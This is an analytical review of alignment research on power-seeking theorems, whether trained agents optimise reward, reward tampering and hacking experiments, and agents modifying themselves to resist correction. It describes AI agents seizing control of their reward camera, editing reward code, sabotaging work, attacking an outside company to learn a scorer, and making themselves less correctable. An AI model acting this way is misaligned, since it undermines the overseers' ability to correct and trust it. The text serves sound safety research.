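Kosoy has suggested that humanity learned roughly as an agent with resets does, with each life as an episode. A single person or small group could rarely end everything, so people could experiment and pass on what they found. Another researcher objected that people also avoid disasters by thinking. Dealing with chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, took scientific knowledge that no one could discover alone in a lifetime, and nobody can test theories of nuclear deterrence by starting wars.

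Kosoy replied that "learning" in her sense means only that the environment is unknown at first. An agent that uses posterior sampling doesn't need to try an action it already knows is bad. But if it gives a 5% probability to a hypothesis under which nuclear war is beneficial, it will act on that hypothesis in 5% of its draws. If nothing changes the probability, war becomes more likely than not after 14 draws. Kosoy expected a suitable agent to discard the hypothesis first, but she had no proof.

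Her critic preferred to give up guarantees that hold for every environment in a broad class and let the agent maximise expected utility under a good fixed prior. Kosoy worries that this could paralyse the agent. If it thinks lifting its left arm might send it to hell, it never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise. She would rather find conditions under which an agent can explore the world in layers, learning enough in each to enter the next safely. She admitted it was unclear whether this adds anything to simply assuming the agent can learn its environment.

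The critic's point seems right for errors of this kind. Kosoy herself accepted that where testing is impossible, the agent has to rely on what it learned from its human advisor, so it depends on the advisor having good judgement.

### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

Several writers on AI risk have argued that capable agents would seek power whatever their goals, because power helps with most goals. Critics replied that this attributes human drives to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the claim into a theorem about MDPs whose reward is unspecified.

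Suppose one action leads to a single final state, where the agent stays forever, and another leads to a junction with a choice of three other final states. The rewards of the four final states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up, and each final state is equally likely to be the best, so going to the junction is optimal three times in four. But an agent that cares only about the next step goes to the junction only half the time, if the junction's reward is drawn from the same distribution.

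Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V⋆(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over reward functions R. This is how well an optimal agent could do from s across many possible goals, leaving out the reward for already being there. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the lone final state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has power 3/4, the average of the best of three.

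A different distribution could reverse the result, since a designer who always gives the lone state the highest reward gets an agent that goes there. In the theorem, "most reward functions" therefore means most rearrangements of the same rewards among the states. For example, the rewards 10, 5, 3 and 0 can go to the four final states in 24 ways. The lone state gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the other three states gets it in 18. The theorem requires the options on one side to include a copy of those on the other. Many environments in which someone can shut down or destroy the agent have this structure, because shutdown leaves it with no further choices.

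Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, though. If they give the highest reward for being switched off, the optimal agent switches itself off, however many alternatives it has. The theorem is therefore better evidence about goals that arise by accident than about carefully specified ones. Even for accidental goals, applying it requires an argument that training doesn't favour the rare exceptions.

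The action that leads to more power is sometimes suboptimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an environment where the action that leads to more power, 3/4 against 2/3, is optimal only one time in three. The same figures can arise when one junction leads to three final states, a second junction reaches two of them a step sooner, and the states on the way earn nothing. The first junction has more power, but going there is optimal only if the best final state is the third, which only the first junction reaches.

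### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It considers any process that turns a setting θ, such as a reward function, into probabilities of different outcomes. The process is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if rearranging θ can turn a setting that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. If n rearrangements always do this and never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many rearrangements of any θ favour B as favour A. The proof pairs each setting that favours A with n different settings that favour B.

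An agent can be far from optimal and still meet this condition. Suppose it goes to the best of the four final states 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It then reaches the lone state 70% of the time when that state is best and 10% of the time when it isn't. The lone state is therefore more likely than the other three combined in only six of the 24 arrangements, the same as for an optimal agent. But a process that always goes to the lone state, whatever θ is, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

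Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly traps and sparse rewards. The agent's first move is one of five actions, including moving down. If it greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many rearrangements favour one of the other four actions as favour moving down. This shows only that the agent tends to choose from the larger set of outcomes, not whether moving down is safe or dangerous. The result bears on power because an agent usually has to stay alive and keep its options open to reach a larger set.

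The paper speculates that more useful learning algorithms will be more retargetable, because their users want to direct them at many different tasks. This is uncertain for a finite training run, because changing the reward for an outcome has no effect if the model never samples that outcome.

### Whether the agent pursues its reward

Turner and Tadepalli say in a footnote that they are speaking loosely when they treat a reward function as a description of a trained agent's goals. Turner had argued in 2022 that reward shapes a policy but does not generally become what the policy optimises. In policy gradient training, reward is a number that determines how the parameters change, and it strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training probably strengthens computations about rubbish and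 bins.

The robot may later learn what the button does. Pressing it would train the robot to press it again and neglect the rubbish, so a robot that cares about the rubbish has a reason not to press the button. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimiser" only if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward.

Turner thinks the convergence theorems mislead people about trained agents because they require an agent that tries everything. Value iteration would eventually send a person across the world for cocaine if the drug's reward were high enough, but people can decline to try it. He also rejects the argument that training selects for agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for agents that want anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

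Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued the opposite in 2022. Suppose a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses. Reward could be the number on the box, or it could be whatever number the camera sees. A capable agent would notice this and test which is true, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent does best by taking control of the camera and using all available resources to keep it.

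A more patient agent, with a discount factor γ closer to 1, has more incentive to run this test. Suppose the agent currently earns 0.9 per step, would earn 1 by controlling the camera, and loses one step's reward if the test fails. With γ = 0.99, success is worth 0.1/(1−γ) = 10, so the test is worthwhile if the agent assigns the camera hypothesis a probability above about 8%. With γ = 0.9999, a probability of 0.1% is enough.

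Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, since it is defined as maximising reward. He disagrees with Cohen, Hutter and Osborne about whether training produces an agent that resembles AIXI. They assume an agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and plans how to get more. A policy network trained with PPO doesn't need to do either. PPO's value network predicts reward, but only to guide training. An agent that chooses its actions by searching for plans with high predicted reward is much closer to the agent they assume.

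An agent that was optimal in every situation, including those where it could control its reward, would take control whenever doing so increased its expected return, regardless of what had motivated it during training. But the convergence theorem for softmax policies implies such optimality only in the limit, so it doesn't show that an agent would behave this way after finite training.

Language models weaken one of Turner's original arguments. He reasoned that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so training can't strengthen thoughts about it. In 2025 he recognised that pretrained models already know the concept of reward. He now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

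### Models trained where rewards can be gamed

Language models often earn reward in unintended ways, for example by writing the expected test answers into their code. This shows that an agent can exploit a faulty reward without anyone teaching it to, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a model would do this whether it aimed to pass the tests or to maximise reward. Turner distinguishes this "specification gaming" from tampering with the reward signal for its own sake.

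A 2024 Anthropic experiment came closer to separating the two. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model edited that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner reads this as support for his view. But Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument concerns much more capable agents that plan far ahead, so it doesn't predict frequent tampering by this model.

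In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users in situations unlike the training tasks. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

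Changing the instructions changed how the same kind of rewarded behaviour generalised, which is good evidence that the reward function alone doesn't determine what an agent learns to pursue. This supports part of Turner's position. But the wider misbehaviour also shows that an agent can become dangerous without having reward as its goal, so his argument is less reassuring than it might seem.

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had attacked an outside company during a test. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. This fits the prediction that capable agents will investigate where their reward comes from, but an agent that only wants to pass a test has the same reason to investigate the scorer.

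Turner says that to prove him wrong, a system would have to choose a higher reward signal over a finished task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, after ordinary training and without instructions to maximise reward. It would also have to act on the signal itself, for example by altering stored rewards or deceiving whoever assigns them. The model's written reasoning isn't enough evidence, since "to get a higher reward" may just mean "to do well".

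### Agents that change how they learn

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the failures of today's deployed agents are instances of problems that reinforcement learning researchers have studied for decades, and that the field's existing tools can diagnose and address them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), another position paper at the same conference, identifies a limit to this approach. Regret guarantees assume a fixed update rule and a fixed set of hypotheses, but an agent that can modify itself may change both.

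A Q-learning agent that shrank its own step sizes too quickly would violate the condition for convergence, and later corrections would hardly move its estimates. It would still update, and its behaviour on familiar tasks might look normal.

Wang and colleagues call an agent "teachable" if it can still learn from corrections after any modification it is allowed to make to itself. They argue that an agent may have an incentive to become less teachable when corrections would reduce the reward it expects. This resembles the agent that plans around interruptions, but this agent alters its own learning rule instead of avoiding the place where interruptions happen.

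A theorem could in principle cover such an agent by treating each self-modification as an action in a larger environment. A modification that ends learning may be a trap, so the agent would need prior knowledge or a mentor to avoid it. The choice of reward also matters, because if people want to stop the warehouse robot from going to the corner, a modification that makes it ignore them can reduce its regret under the scanner's reward.

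The evidence that this happens in practice is thin. Wang and colleagues trained one version of a small classifier up to a fixed limit and another well beyond it, then gave both the same corrective training. The longer-trained version improved by 0.0044 on new examples, compared with 0.0050 for the other. The reported spreads, 0.0033 and 0.0039, are several times larger than the difference. Neither version modified its own learning rule, so the study concerns the effect of long training, not an agent's incentive to resist correction. Wang and colleagues describe the experiment as a toy illustration.

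Its practical proposal doesn't depend on that result. Before accepting a self-modification, developers would apply a fixed set of corrections to the modified agent and measure how much its behaviour changes, including on cases outside the set. They would reject any modification that makes the agent too hard to correct, even if it improves performance. The agent must not be able to modify this check. Otherwise, it could remove the check and then its own ability to learn from corrections.
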